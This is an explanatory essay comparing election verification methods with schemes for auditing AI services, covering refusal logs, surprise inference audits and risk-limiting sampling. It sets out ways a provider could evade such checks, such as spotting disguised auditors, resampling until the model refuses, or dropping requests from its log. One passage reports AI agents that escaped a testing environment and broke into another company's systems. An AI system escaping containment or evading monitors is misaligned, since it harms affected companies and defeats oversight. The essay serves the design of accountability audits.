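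The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could secretly decrypt individual votes. Turner, a journalist at the news site Digit, reports that the association has since decided to require only two. This protects against another lost key but lets two dishonest trustees read individual votes together. Takoma Park made a similar choice in 2009, when any two of its four trustees could produce the count. ElectionGuard lets the election's organisers choose how many trustees are needed.

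Having several guardians also provides less independence than it appears to. Benaloh and colleagues report that guardians in the elections so far essentially followed the organisers' instructions blindly and used equipment the organisers supplied.

An AI operator would not need guardians to count its refusals, because it already sees the requests and replies. It could use plain commitments, but it would have to keep the random number behind each one. If it lost that number, it could not open the log entry, and outsiders could not tell an accident from a cover-up. An auditor would therefore have to count every entry the operator fails to open as a failed check. Otherwise, the operator could discard the numbers for entries it wanted to hide.

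### Two voters, one code

A clash attack gives two voters the same code. It relies on each voter assuming that the code she finds on the public list belongs only to her ballot.

Ann and Ben both vote for Smith. A rigged scanner gives Ben a copy of Ann's code, lists one ballot for the two of them and adds a ballot for Jones in place of the other. Ann and Ben each find their code on the list, and the number of ballots still equals the number of voters, but one vote has moved from Smith to Jones. The scanner can pick two voters who made the same choice because it has already read their ballots. The 2014 pamphlet by Benaloh and colleagues describes a simpler version, in which the election authority assigns one pseudonym to several people who are likely to vote the same way.

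ElectionGuard gives each ballot a random identifier, and anyone can check the record to confirm that no identifier appears twice. This wouldn't expose the trick on Ann and Ben, because their shared ballot appears only once. They could discover it by comparing slips, or Ben might notice that the website lists his ballot as cast before he arrived. A challenge could also reveal it, because if Ben challenges his ballot, the list should show its code as opened, but Ann expects to find the same code among the cast ballots.

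AI users often send identical prompts, especially when a trick for getting past a filter becomes popular. If each receipt were a hash of only the prompt and the outcome, users with the same prompt and outcome would get identical receipts even from an honest operator. If a thousand people used the same trick and all got a dangerous answer, a dishonest operator could log one answer and give everyone a receipt for it. Each user would find an entry that correctly described the exchange. Unlike the scanner, which had to invent a vote for Jones, the operator wouldn't need to invent entries to replace the 999 it left out, because no outsider knows how long the log should be.

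The users' software could prevent this by adding a fresh random number to every request and checking that the log entry contains it. Someone other than the operator would have to supply the software, because the operator's software could give two users the same number.

### What an AI operator could copy

An operator could adopt the order of events directly. Its system would decide on a request, write a log entry and send the user a signed commitment to that entry along with the reply. The user's software would wait until it had received both before indicating whether the entry should be opened. If the user had received an answer but the opened entry recorded a refusal, she would know that the log was wrong. Proving it to others would also require evidence of the reply, such as the operator's signature on it.

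Challenges would be easier to accommodate than in an election. An AI user can ordinarily keep and share her exchange, so the operator could open her entry and still count it. Her software could check all her entries automatically. Random challenges would remain useful for checks that are too demanding to run every time, such as repeating a model's computation, and researchers have proposed surprise audits of this kind for language models.

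However, the user could check only part of the entry. A voter can recognise a wrong record because she knows which candidate she chose. An AI user knows what she asked and what came back, but not which filter examined her request or which model replied. Opening the entry would show her what the operator had recorded about them, but she could not tell whether that record was accurate.

The operator would also know which accounts never request an opening. These would probably include the accounts of people who got help with a weapon and of many businesses whose programs send requests without anyone reading the receipts. The operator could falsify those accounts' entries with little risk of being caught, just as a rigged scanner could have altered College Park's mail-in ballots. To prevent this, the software would have to request openings at random for every account by default.

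### The missing count of voters

The operator could also publish the commitments so that users could look for their own entries. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Early versions of ElectionGuard used about a megabyte per ballot, or a terabyte for a million ballots, mostly because of the encryption and proofs. A commitment alone needs 32 bytes, so a list covering a billion requests would need 32 gigabytes.

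There would still be no independent figure to compare such a list with. ElectionGuard can verify how many ballots the count includes but not where they came from. Benaloh and colleagues warn that when the list of people who voted is not public, it is very difficult to rule out that insiders added ballots.

In College Park, poll workers checked in voters on electronic poll books before giving them ballots. "We know exactly how many people checked in," the city's election chief, John Payne, told Hughes (2023). He said officials tracked the counters on both the poll books and the scanners. KnowInk supplied the poll books, and a different company, Hart InterCivic, supplied the scanners. Observers could also stand at the door and count voters themselves.

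One customer of an AI service can send any number of requests, so the closest equivalent to the poll book would be a counter of incoming requests that someone other than the operator controls.

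## IMMACULATE: surprise audits of a language model service

An AI user who opens her log entry still can't tell whether the recorded model wrote her reply. Checking would mean repeating the model's computation, which takes too much computing power to do for every request. In *IMMACULATE* (February 2026), Guo, Qu and colleagues proposed checking only a small fraction of requests, sent by an auditor posing as an ordinary customer. They reason that a provider that cheats for money has to cheat often, so a few thousand surprise checks should catch it.

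IMMACULATE considers three ways a provider can cheat. The provider can answer with a smaller model, run the advertised model with lower-precision numbers to save computation, or bill for hidden reasoning that the model never produced.

### One audit, step by step

Before the service opens, the provider commits to a secret reference model by publishing its hash. The reference model is the advertised model computed at full numerical precision. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that such a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone still has to confirm that the hashed model is the one on sale.

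The auditor then sends a question from an ordinary-looking account. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, then picks one entry using the scores and a random number. The provider's server records the scores and returns a commitment to them along with the reply, as it does for every customer. The records take about a kilobyte per token, and the provider can delete them after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.

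Once the reply arrives, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof. As in a Benaloh challenge, the provider has fixed its record before learning that anyone will check it. The proof must show that the recorded scores lead to the reply the auditor received, and how far those scores are from the reference model's scores for the same text.

### Why an exact rerun fails

An honest provider could fail the obvious test, which is to run the reference model on the same question and compare the two texts. Graphics processors (GPUs) round numbers as they go, so the result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

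The order of operations on a real GPU can depend on how many other requests it is processing at the time. Two honest runs can therefore choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that a single changed token then changes every later one.

Guo and colleagues make the reference model follow the original reply instead. At each step it computes its own scores but continues with the token the provider's server produced. This gives one distance per token, and the researchers call the distribution of these distances the logit distance distribution. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the provider's copy gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and the reference gives 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05.

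When the provider runs the model honestly, rounding rarely produces a large distance. For Meta's Llama 3 70B at the usual 16-bit precision, 0.017% of distances were above 0.1. Running the model at 8 bits raised this to 1.7%, and replacing it with the much smaller Llama 3 8B raised it to 11%. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens have distances above a chosen threshold.

### Detection rates and false alarms

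The researchers tested four open models on one dataset of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They tried 8-bit precision on all four models, but tried substituting a smaller model for only two. They did not test inflated bills, arguing mathematically that these are a special case of model substitution. The last column of the table applies the formula for random checks to their results.

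| Form of cheating | Chance that an audit flags a mishandled request | Audits for a 95% chance of a flag if 10% of requests are mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 42% to 99% | 70 to 29 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision | 1.3% to 10.3% | 2,300 to 290 |

Guo and colleagues plan for a slightly worse case, in which an audit recognises only 1% of mishandled requests. If the provider mishandles 10% of all requests, each audit has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of producing a flag. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one flag is then

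ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

That is very few for a service with billions of requests a day. Recording the scores and committing to them reduced the provider's throughput by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the question, but the provider has to produce one only when an auditor asks.

Honest replies can also cause flags, so a single flag doesn't prove that a provider cheated. IMMACULATE therefore suggests allowing up to three flags in 3,000 audits a day. The cheating provider in the example would exceed this limit on about 35% of days, and its chance of staying within the limit every day for 30 days would be about two in a million.

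IMMACULATE estimates that fewer than one honest reply in 100,000 causes a flag. At that rate, an honest provider would almost never exceed the limit. The rate was too low to measure directly, and none of the honest replies in the tests caused a flag, so IMMACULATE fits a curve to the most extreme honest results and extrapolates. By itself, a run of 3,000 honest replies without a flag rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, an honest provider would exceed the limit as often as the cheating one. An accusation would therefore depend heavily on the fitted curve.

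Other methods can detect a substituted model without the provider's help, which makes them easier to use than IMMACULATE. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's replies with those of the official service. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses replies alone to estimate what share of requests an intermediary has sent to another model. But the reseller test needs an official service that the auditor trusts, and there is none when the suspect is the company that made the model. Replies alone also can't expose inflated bills for hidden reasoning.

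### Can the auditor stay hidden?

The scheme works only if the provider cannot recognise an auditor before it replies. Election researchers have studied the same problem with ballot-marking devices, touchscreen machines that print a voter's choices on paper. Under one proposal, officials would pose as voters on election day and compare the printouts with what they entered. Stark and Xie (2019) argue in *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* that such tests cannot reliably expose a hacked device.

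Catching a device that alters 1% of ballots at random would take about 300 tests. A device can serve only about 140 voters in a day, so the tests would leave no time for voting. A competent attacker wouldn't choose ballots at random anyway. She could program the device to alter votes only when a voter takes more than ten minutes and changes at least two selections, and testers who vote quickly would never see a wrong printout. Stark and Xie compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected when a car was being tested.

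To imitate real voters more closely, officials would have to observe them in ways that would destroy the secrecy of the ballot. Stark and Xie estimate that voters could use a device in about six million distinguishable ways under optimistic assumptions, and about 10^47 under more realistic ones. Even with the optimistic figure and unlimited tests, officials would first have to observe more than a million voters in minute detail to have a 95% chance of catching changes to 5% of votes. If the tests don't imitate a group of voters at all, running more of them won't reveal cheating confined to that group.

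The shortage of voters is less of a problem for AI audits. Median turnout in American counties was 2,980 in 2018, whereas an auditor can send a large AI service 3,000 extra requests without disrupting it. Imitating customers is probably harder than imitating voters, because a request can contain any text and may continue a conversation that began weeks ago. A provider that used a cheaper model only for long legal documents in Dutch would pass every audit made up of mathematics problems and trivia. The provider also has full records of how its customers behave, which the auditor lacks.

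Each audit also reveals to the provider that the account belongs to an auditor. An auditor who runs 3,000 audits a day would need a constant supply of new accounts with plausible histories. If the provider recognised nine out of ten auditors and treated them honestly, the chance that an audit raises a flag would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the auditor would need 30,000 audits instead of 3,000.

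Letting real customers demand the proofs, as ordinary voters do in ElectionGuard, would be safer because the provider would have no separate group of testers to recognise. A customer's software could request proofs for a random sample of her exchanges. Because proofs are slow, the provider would need to limit these requests, and a public random number could decide which exchanges to prove.

The provider must commit to its records before anyone draws that number. Lim and Yong's related system proves randomly chosen parts of a computation. If a provider can work out the sample from its own commitments, it can keep trying until the sample misses the fault. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model. Lim and Yong also note that a provider may refuse to produce a proof once it sees what the auditor has selected, which should count as a failed check.

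Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, considered another approach that needs no disguise, which is to watch how many voters reject their printouts and ask for a new ballot. Stark and Xie calculate that if 7% of affected voters noticed an error, a contest with a 1% margin would need about 450,000 voters for the extra rejections to stand out reliably. Large AI services have enough users for an unusual rise in complaints to be visible, but the complaints mostly go to the operator.

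### Cheating that saves no money

Guo and colleagues assume that the provider wants to save on computing or inflate its bills, and that it misbehaves on at least 10% of requests. They exclude a provider that spends extra money to give different answers. These assumptions are reasonable for model substitution, because the provider saves more when it sends more requests to the cheaper model. They are much less reasonable for refusals, because a company might want to look strict to a regulator or give its rivals worse answers, and neither goal requires it to save on computing or cheat often.

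Such a company could exploit the random numbers that decide between tokens, since the server chooses them in this scheme. Suppose the declared model refuses a borderline request three times in ten. A provider that wanted more refusals could rerun the model until it refused, after about three attempts on average, and return only that reply. The recorded scores would be genuine, so the audit would find nothing wrong. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, explicitly states that a newer proof system does not protect against this kind of manipulation. Solberg's system prevents it by deriving the random choices from a number that the customer supplies.

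Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 didn't fit the assumptions either. Where it adjusted the model's internal activity, the scores would have differed from the reference model's, and an audit might have detected the change. But Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only 0.03% of traffic. If audits detected 42% of the affected requests, the lowest rate measured for a smaller model, it would take about 24,000 audits to have a 95% chance of at least one flag. At a 1% detection rate, it would take about a million.

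### Failures too rare to meet

Some failures matter even when they are much rarer than that. If a filter lets through one dangerous answer in every million requests, a service with a billion requests a day would give about a thousand dangerous answers daily. An auditor who recognises every such answer would still need about three million random checks for a 95% chance of seeing one. At 3,000 checks a day, this would take more than two and a half years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model long before then. If each check required a proof that took 400 times as long as a reply, the proofs would take as much time as answering 1.2 billion requests.

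The auditor could find failures sooner by sending requests that are likely to defeat the filter. But these requests would make the auditor easier to recognise and, like the Reuters tests of Grok, wouldn't show how often ordinary users defeat the filter.

### Who vouches for the proof

The prototype used trusted hardware, although Guo and colleagues say that their scheme works without it. It produced its proofs inside a TDX enclave, a protected environment on an Intel processor that can sign a statement about the program it ran, so the auditor still has to trust Intel's hardware. Calibration of the flagging rule also takes place in a trusted environment, where the provider runs both its normal model and the cheaper version that the audit should catch. Everyday requests don't need special GPUs, since only the audited ones need the enclave.

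A purely cryptographic proof could replace the enclave, and such proofs are becoming cheaper. In Solberg's system, proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, so 3,000 proofs would cost about $190. However, the provider would have to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its preferred token matches the ordinary model's at only 86% of positions. The proofs also leak information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose secret weights. At 3,000 audits a day, that would take about a week.

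FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), keeps the weights hidden. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, the default setting checks only one token, and a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. This is a serious gap for auditing refusals, because a filter can stop a reply halfway through.

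### What a proof of a refusal would need

Proof that the declared model ran is useful by itself. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that it would let an auditor confirm that the running model is the one outside testers evaluated. But a service can refuse a request without running the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that filters could also make a service less honest on sensitive questions, even if the company had trained the model to be honest.

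When a filter blocks a request before the model starts, there are no scores to commit to, so IMMACULATE has nothing to check. Because a refusal is the cheapest reply, a provider could save money by refusing expensive requests and blaming its safety policy, and still pass every audit of the requests it answered.

To close this gap, the provider would have to commit to its filter, the score at which the filter blocks a request, and the rule that decides what happens next. For the chemist whose question about drug design went to Claude Opus 5, the provider would have to prove that it ran the declared filter on her text, any stored memory, and any attached files. It would also have to prove that the score was high enough to trigger a switch, that the declared rule selected Opus 5, and that Opus 5 wrote the reply. If Fable had answered instead, the provider would have to prove that the score stayed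 below the limit. Song's system does not cover separate filters, but Song suggests that a provider could publish a commitment to each one, as it does for the main model.

Rounding would cause trouble again here. If the filter blocks requests that score 0.5 or more, the same request might score 0.4999 on one run and 0.5001 on the next. An auditor who tolerates rounding errors would have to accept either decision, so the provider could decide such cases as it liked. A filter that used only whole numbers would prevent this. Exact proofs may be more practical for a filter than for a large model, since the filter only has to produce a verdict.

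The rule that chooses the model may also depend on the platform, the type of account and how much the operator trusts the customer. A proof could show that the operator applied its rule correctly to an account marked as suspicious, but not that the account deserved the mark. If the operator drops a request at intake, the user gets an error message with no commitment, so she cannot demand a proof.

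## Risk-limiting audits and the problem of missing ballots

IMMACULATE's auditors check only requests they sent themselves. To learn how an operator treated everyone else, an auditor would have to draw entries at random from the operator's log, but the log has no entries for requests the operator dropped at intake. Election auditors have a similar problem when they sample paper ballots and some of the ballots are missing.

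Bernhard and colleagues define their main tool, the risk-limiting audit, by two properties. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a known minimum chance of correcting the result, and it never changes a result that is right. A result is wrong if a full and accurate hand count of the paper ballots would show a different winner. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit corrects a wrong result at least 95% of the time.

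Officials could meet this definition by rolling a 20-sided die and counting every ballot by hand unless it came up 1. Practical audits give the same guarantee with much less work when the reported winner really won. They don't check the exact totals, which *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) calls practically impossible to get right.

### A ballot-polling audit

The simplest widely tried method comes from *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates. Auditors draw ballots at random, read them by hand and keep a running score. They need the reported totals but not the machine's reading of any single ballot. *Auditing Indian Elections*, by Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), sets out the steps.

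Suppose Smith reportedly beat Jones with 55% of the vote, and the risk limit is 5%. The score starts at 1. Each ballot for Smith multiplies it by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, and each ballot for Jones multiplies it by 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. The auditors confirm Smith's win if the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Otherwise they keep drawing ballots, and they can switch to a full hand count at any time.

Requiring a score of 20 gives a wrong result at most a 5% chance of passing, however often the auditors look at the score. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the election was a tie, she is as likely to multiply her money by 1.1 as by 0.9, so on average she neither gains nor loses. If she had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, she could stop there and average more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game. If Smith actually lost, the game is worse than fair, so her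 chance of reaching $20 is still at most one in 20.

If Smith really did get 55%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

per ballot. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3, which takes about 600 ballots. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give the approximation 2 ln(1/*α*)/*m*², where *α* is the risk limit and *m* is the margin. Halving the margin to 5% raises the expected number to 2,400. The size of the election hardly matters, but luck does, and Ottoboni and colleagues suggest planning for two to four times the expected number to have about a 90% chance of finishing.

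If the voting system keeps a record of how it read each ballot, auditors can compare these records with the paper instead. The number of ballots they must check then grows with 1/*m* rather than 1/*m*². *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) puts this number at around 1,200 for a statewide contest in Connecticut with a 1% margin. The polling formula gives 60,000. An audit of refusals would resemble this comparison, because each log entry records a decision that a reviewer could compare with her own.

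### Audits as bets

BRAVO sets its multipliers from the reported result, so an error in that result can create a lot of unnecessary work. If Smith won with 52% rather than the reported 55%, there is a nearly even chance that the score never reaches 20 and officials have to count every ballot to confirm a correct winner. Stark's ALPHA updates its estimate of the winner's share after each ballot and adjusts the multipliers. In some of Stark's examples where the reported totals were wrong but the reported winner was right, ALPHA needed 100,000 times fewer ballots than BRAVO.

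In *RiLACS*, Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) treat an audit as a series of bets and show that it can test any claim about an average. Suppose an auditor wants to rule out that a share *μ* of items are of a certain kind, and expects the true share to be *η*. She multiplies her score by *η*/*μ* when she draws an item of that kind, and by (1 − *η*)/(1 − *μ*) when she doesn't. With *μ* = 50% and *η* = 55%, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, as in the Smith audit. With *μ* = 1%, the same rule can test a claim that an operator mishandled fewer than 1% of requests.

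Researchers already audit algorithms this way. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) imagine a sceptic who bets that a model treats two groups differently and whose money grows if she is right. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the audit detected the change without exceeding its permitted rate of false alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses a betting test to detect a service that diverts 30% of its requests to another model. The test needed about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a smaller model from the same family, and about 68 for a different substitute.

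These audits, however, put the burden of proof on the auditor. Chugg and colleagues presume that the model is fair until the sceptic has won enough money. In a risk-limiting audit, the announced result is presumed wrong until the ballots show otherwise. If the auditor's budget runs out early, the fairness audit ends with no finding against the company, while the election result remains unconfirmed. The election rule seems better suited to a company's claims about its own refusals, because the company holds the evidence.

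### The manifest and the compliance audit

Auditors who draw the number 17,256 use a ballot manifest to find the corresponding ballot. The manifest lists the containers of ballots and the number of ballots in each. In an example from *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012), number 17,256 might be the 142nd ballot in the 89th group.

A manifest has to be accurate, because the audit's guarantee can fail if errors in the group sizes are about as large as the margin. It also has to be independent of the voting software, so officials often count every group by hand. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this counting takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

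Before sampling, officials should also carry out a compliance audit to check whether anyone has lost, added, altered or substituted ballots. Without strong evidence that the paper is sound, Bañuelos and Stark write, "a risk-limiting audit is mere theater". If someone replaced 2,000 ballots for Smith with ballots for Jones the night before, a random sample would reflect the altered pile.

In the 2016 presidential election, about three quarters of American voters used systems that produced a paper record they could check. Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had adequate laws to protect those records and provide evidence that they had been protected.

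A complete and undamaged paper trail can still mislead. India's voting machines print a slip for each vote and drop it into a sealed box. Mohanty and colleagues report a warning from Sandeep Shukla, a computer scientist in Kanpur, that a machine could add an electronic vote and print a matching slip when the voter wasn't looking. Observers could not confirm that each voter produced only one slip, and auditors who compared the slips with the electronic votes would find that they matched. An AI operator's log has the same weakness, because the operator's software both handles the requests and writes the entries.

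A hash chain would not be enough for a compliance audit of such a log, because an entry can be false when it is first recorded. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied a developer who reports a model's response to one input as its response to another. In tests on 1,500 small classifiers, detecting the swap depended on access to the models' internal layers.

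Outside auditors seldom get to examine the evidence so closely. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms may establish useful facts, but it is a poor substitute for a compliance audit.

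### Counting missing ballots as the worst possible

Officials sometimes know that a manifest is incomplete. Bañuelos and Stark consider an election with 23,000 ballots whose manifest lists only 22,371, leaving 629 missing. (Their paper gives the total as 24,000 at one point, but 629 missing ballots implies 23,000.) Auditors could cautiously assume that all 629 were votes for Jones and reduce Smith's margin accordingly, but Bañuelos and Stark found a simpler method.

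The auditors draw random numbers from 1 to 23,000, not from 1 to 22,371. When a number leads to a ballot, they read it. When it doesn't, they assume the missing ballot is the one that would hurt the reported winner most. In a contest with several losing candidates, they treat it as a vote for all of them at once, even though no voter could cast such a ballot. Whatever the missing ballot showed, this can only make the audit harder to pass, so a wrong result still has at most a 5% chance of passing. The same rule applies when a box holds 140 ballots but the manifest lists 142.

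Missing ballots make the audit longer. If Smith has 55% of the ballots that auditors can find, and 2.7% of draws land on a missing ballot and multiply the score by 0.9, the expected number of draws rises from about 600 to about 1,500.

The method doesn't require officials to know how many ballots are missing. An upper bound on the number cast is enough, but a loose bound makes a full count more likely. If officials knew only that voters had cast no more than 24,000 ballots, nearly 7% of the draws would find no ballot. In about three audits out of four, the score would then fail to reach 20, and officials would have to count every ballot. Yet Smith leads by 2,237, so the 1,629 ballots that could be missing would not change the winner even if all of them were for Jones.

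The bound must come from a source other than the manifest. The number of registered voters gives a weak bound, and the number of signatures in the poll books gives a tighter one. Without a bound, or with only a very weak one, Bañuelos and Stark concede that their method won't help, but they doubt any method could. If the manifest lists more ballots than the bound allows, somebody may have stuffed the ballot box. They recommend an investigation in that case because statistics can't fix the problem.

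*MERGE* (Adida, Caron and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to American military voters overseas, whose paper ballots often arrive late. Each voter sends an electronic record immediately and posts a paper ballot. If the paper ballot hasn't arrived when auditors want to see it, they treat it as the worst possible ballot. The system uses digital signatures and encryption throughout, but it still assumes an accurate count of the people who took part, an assumption Adida and colleagues call "unavoidable".

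### A log with 629 missing requests

Suppose an AI operator publishes a log of 22,371 requests and says that it mishandled fewer than 1% of those it received. A party outside its control counted 23,000 incoming requests over the same period. The missing 629 are 2.7% of the total. Under the worst-case rule, the auditor has to treat all of them as mishandled, so the operator's claim would lack support even if she read the entire log and found every decision correct.

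The operator is asking others to believe a claim about 629 requests for which it can produce no record. The claim could still be true, since the 629 could all have been harmless requests lost to a network fault.

An auditor can tolerate some missing requests. The table shows the betting rule applied to the claim that under 1% of requests were mishandled, with a risk limit of 5%. Its figures hold if every logged decision turns out to be correct and the auditor sets her multipliers to suit the number of missing requests.

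| Requests missing out of 23,000 | Share missing | Expected draws to support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 300 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 660 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1,500 |
| 200 | 0.9% | More than 23,000, so reading the whole log is quicker |
| 629 | 2.7% | No number is enough |

Without the outside count, an auditor cannot use the log to draw conclusions about all the requests the operator received. The 22,371 entries could be the complete record, or the operator could have received 40,000 requests and logged only the ones it handled well. The auditor could still calculate the share of logged requests that the operator mishandled, but the operator could lower that share by leaving out its mistakes. The outside count would have to come from a record that the operator does not write, such as one kept by a network relay or the customers' own software.

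The percentage error in the count can be no larger than roughly the rate of dangerous answers the service claims. If a service receives a billion requests and claims fewer than one dangerous answer per million, at most 1,000 requests can be missing. An outside count that was off by 0.1% would leave a million requests in doubt.

Fuller and colleagues propose a method that works with a rougher count. Officials can estimate the number of ballots in each box to within about 10% by weighing it, while the scanner reports an exact number that nobody has to trust. The auditors first check that the scanner's numbers are consistent with the weights. They then choose some boxes at random, giving larger boxes a higher chance, and count those by hand. If the hand counts are all close enough to the scanner's numbers, those numbers are probably accurate for nearly all the ballots. For California at a 3%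 margin, Fuller and colleagues estimate that this would make a ballot-polling audit about 27 times faster.

An operator could similarly commit to the exact number of requests it received each hour, and an auditor could check randomly chosen hours against a precise outside count. An outside party would have to record the requests as they arrive, because they can't be recounted later the way ballots in a box can.

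Matching totals are not enough either, because an operator could drop 629 requests and invent 629 others without changing the length of the log. To catch this, the auditor would need an outside record of individual requests, such as a hash of each. She could look for dropped requests by checking a sample from that record against the log, and for invented ones by checking a sample of log entries against the record.

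She would also have to check for duplicates, as Fuller and colleagues do in audits that start from the paper. If several ballots carry the same printed identifier, they all match one row of the electronic record, which leaves other rows free for invented votes. Auditors who draw only paper never see those rows, so they have to look for repeated identifiers in their sample. This is the clash attack again, but auditors detect it with a statistical test instead of relying on two voters to compare slips.

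### No winner and no margin

An election audit checks whether the reported winner got the most votes, because that is how the law decides who wins. No comparable rule sets the 1% in the operator's claim. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use betting to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and they too have to choose a minimum level of performance before they start. This choice can decide the verdict, since a log with 100 requests missing out of 23,000 could support a claim of under 1% but not under 0.4%. Mohanty and colleagues say that legislation or regulation should ideally set the risk limit, so that auditors can't adjust how closely they examine a contest. The threshold in an AI audit would need the same protection.

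Financial auditing may be a closer model than voting for auditing refusals. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu et al., 2023) describes how to estimate the fraction of money misstated in a company's transactions, to a chosen accuracy and confidence level. The audit has no winner to confirm, and it can be made more likely to draw some transactions than others, based on predictions of where the errors are. An auditor of refusals could likewise draw more of the entries that another AI model had flagged as doubtful, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

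An average can also hide a concentrated failure. If biology questions make up 0.5% of requests, an operator could mishandle every one of them and still truthfully claim an error rate below 1%. Zhou and colleagues test whether any sufficiently large group of inputs falls below the threshold, and they let the auditor pursue whatever looks weak. Their method sometimes needed only 20 observations to reach a conclusion. But such an audit, like the Reuters tests of Grok, gives no reliable overall rate, and a system may pass only because the auditor was weak.

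### Judging whether a refusal was right

In an election audit, people settle the vote on a ballot by reading the paper. Some marks are ambiguous, but most take a few seconds to read, and observers from both parties can watch. A reviewer of an AI log entry has to decide whether the operator's policy forbade a request, perhaps one about a toxin from someone who may or may not be a chemist. Zhou and colleagues note that judging AI outputs often requires costly expert work, which is why developers commonly test only 10 to 50 cases. The reviewer also needs the text of the request and the reply, which a log that keeps only hashes doesn't provide.

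The auditor's mistakes limit what the audit can show. If she wrongly marks 2% of correct decisions as errors, a faultless operator will appear to mishandle 2% of its requests, and the audit can never support a claim that its error rate is under 1%. She may also pass a careless operator if she tends to excuse borderline decisions.

Several reviewers could judge each entry independently, but they will sometimes disagree, as researchers studying Grok's images did. The auditor could treat disputed entries like missing ballots and count them all against the operator. Disagreement over 1% of the requests would then defeat the claim, even if the log was complete and the operator had always followed its policy.

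## A proposed public log of AI refusals

An auditor can review refusals only if the operator keeps a log that outsiders can check. Kamimura, who cited the Grok incident as a reason for such a log, has specified one in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Version 04 appeared on October 24, 2026. An operator that followed it would record every request before deciding whether to refuse it, record the outcome afterwards, and register both records in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. An auditor could then look for requests with no recorded outcome.

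### Four kinds of entry

When a request arrives, the operator's system must create an ATTEMPT entry before any safety check begins. The entry contains a unique identifier, the time, the name of the system, the type of input and a hash of the prompt. After the check, the system creates exactly one outcome entry: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced content, or ERROR if something broke. The outcome entry repeats the ATTEMPT's identifier so that a checker can match the two.

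In Kamimura's example, a user sends text and a picture to an image generator. One second later, the system records a DENY with a confidence score of 0.94 and the category "NCII_RISK", where NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.

The category, the score, the model name, the policy name and a hash of the model's output are all optional. An entry with only the required fields shows that the operator claims to have refused some request at some time, but not under which rule. A policy name such as "content-safety-v2" helps only if the auditor can find out what that policy contained on the day of the refusal. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that could fill this gap by recording which model versions and safety policies were in use and who approved them, although the organisation being audited would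 write that log too.

### How a log proves that it contains an entry

The draft relies on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general design for transparency logs that became an IETF standard in June 2026. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues compare it to having a document notarised. The operator signs an entry and sends it to a transparency service, which keeps the log. The service checks the signature, adds the entry and returns a signed receipt.

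The receipt uses a tree of hashes to prove that an entry is in the log. In a log with eight entries, the service hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry in the log, and the service signs it.

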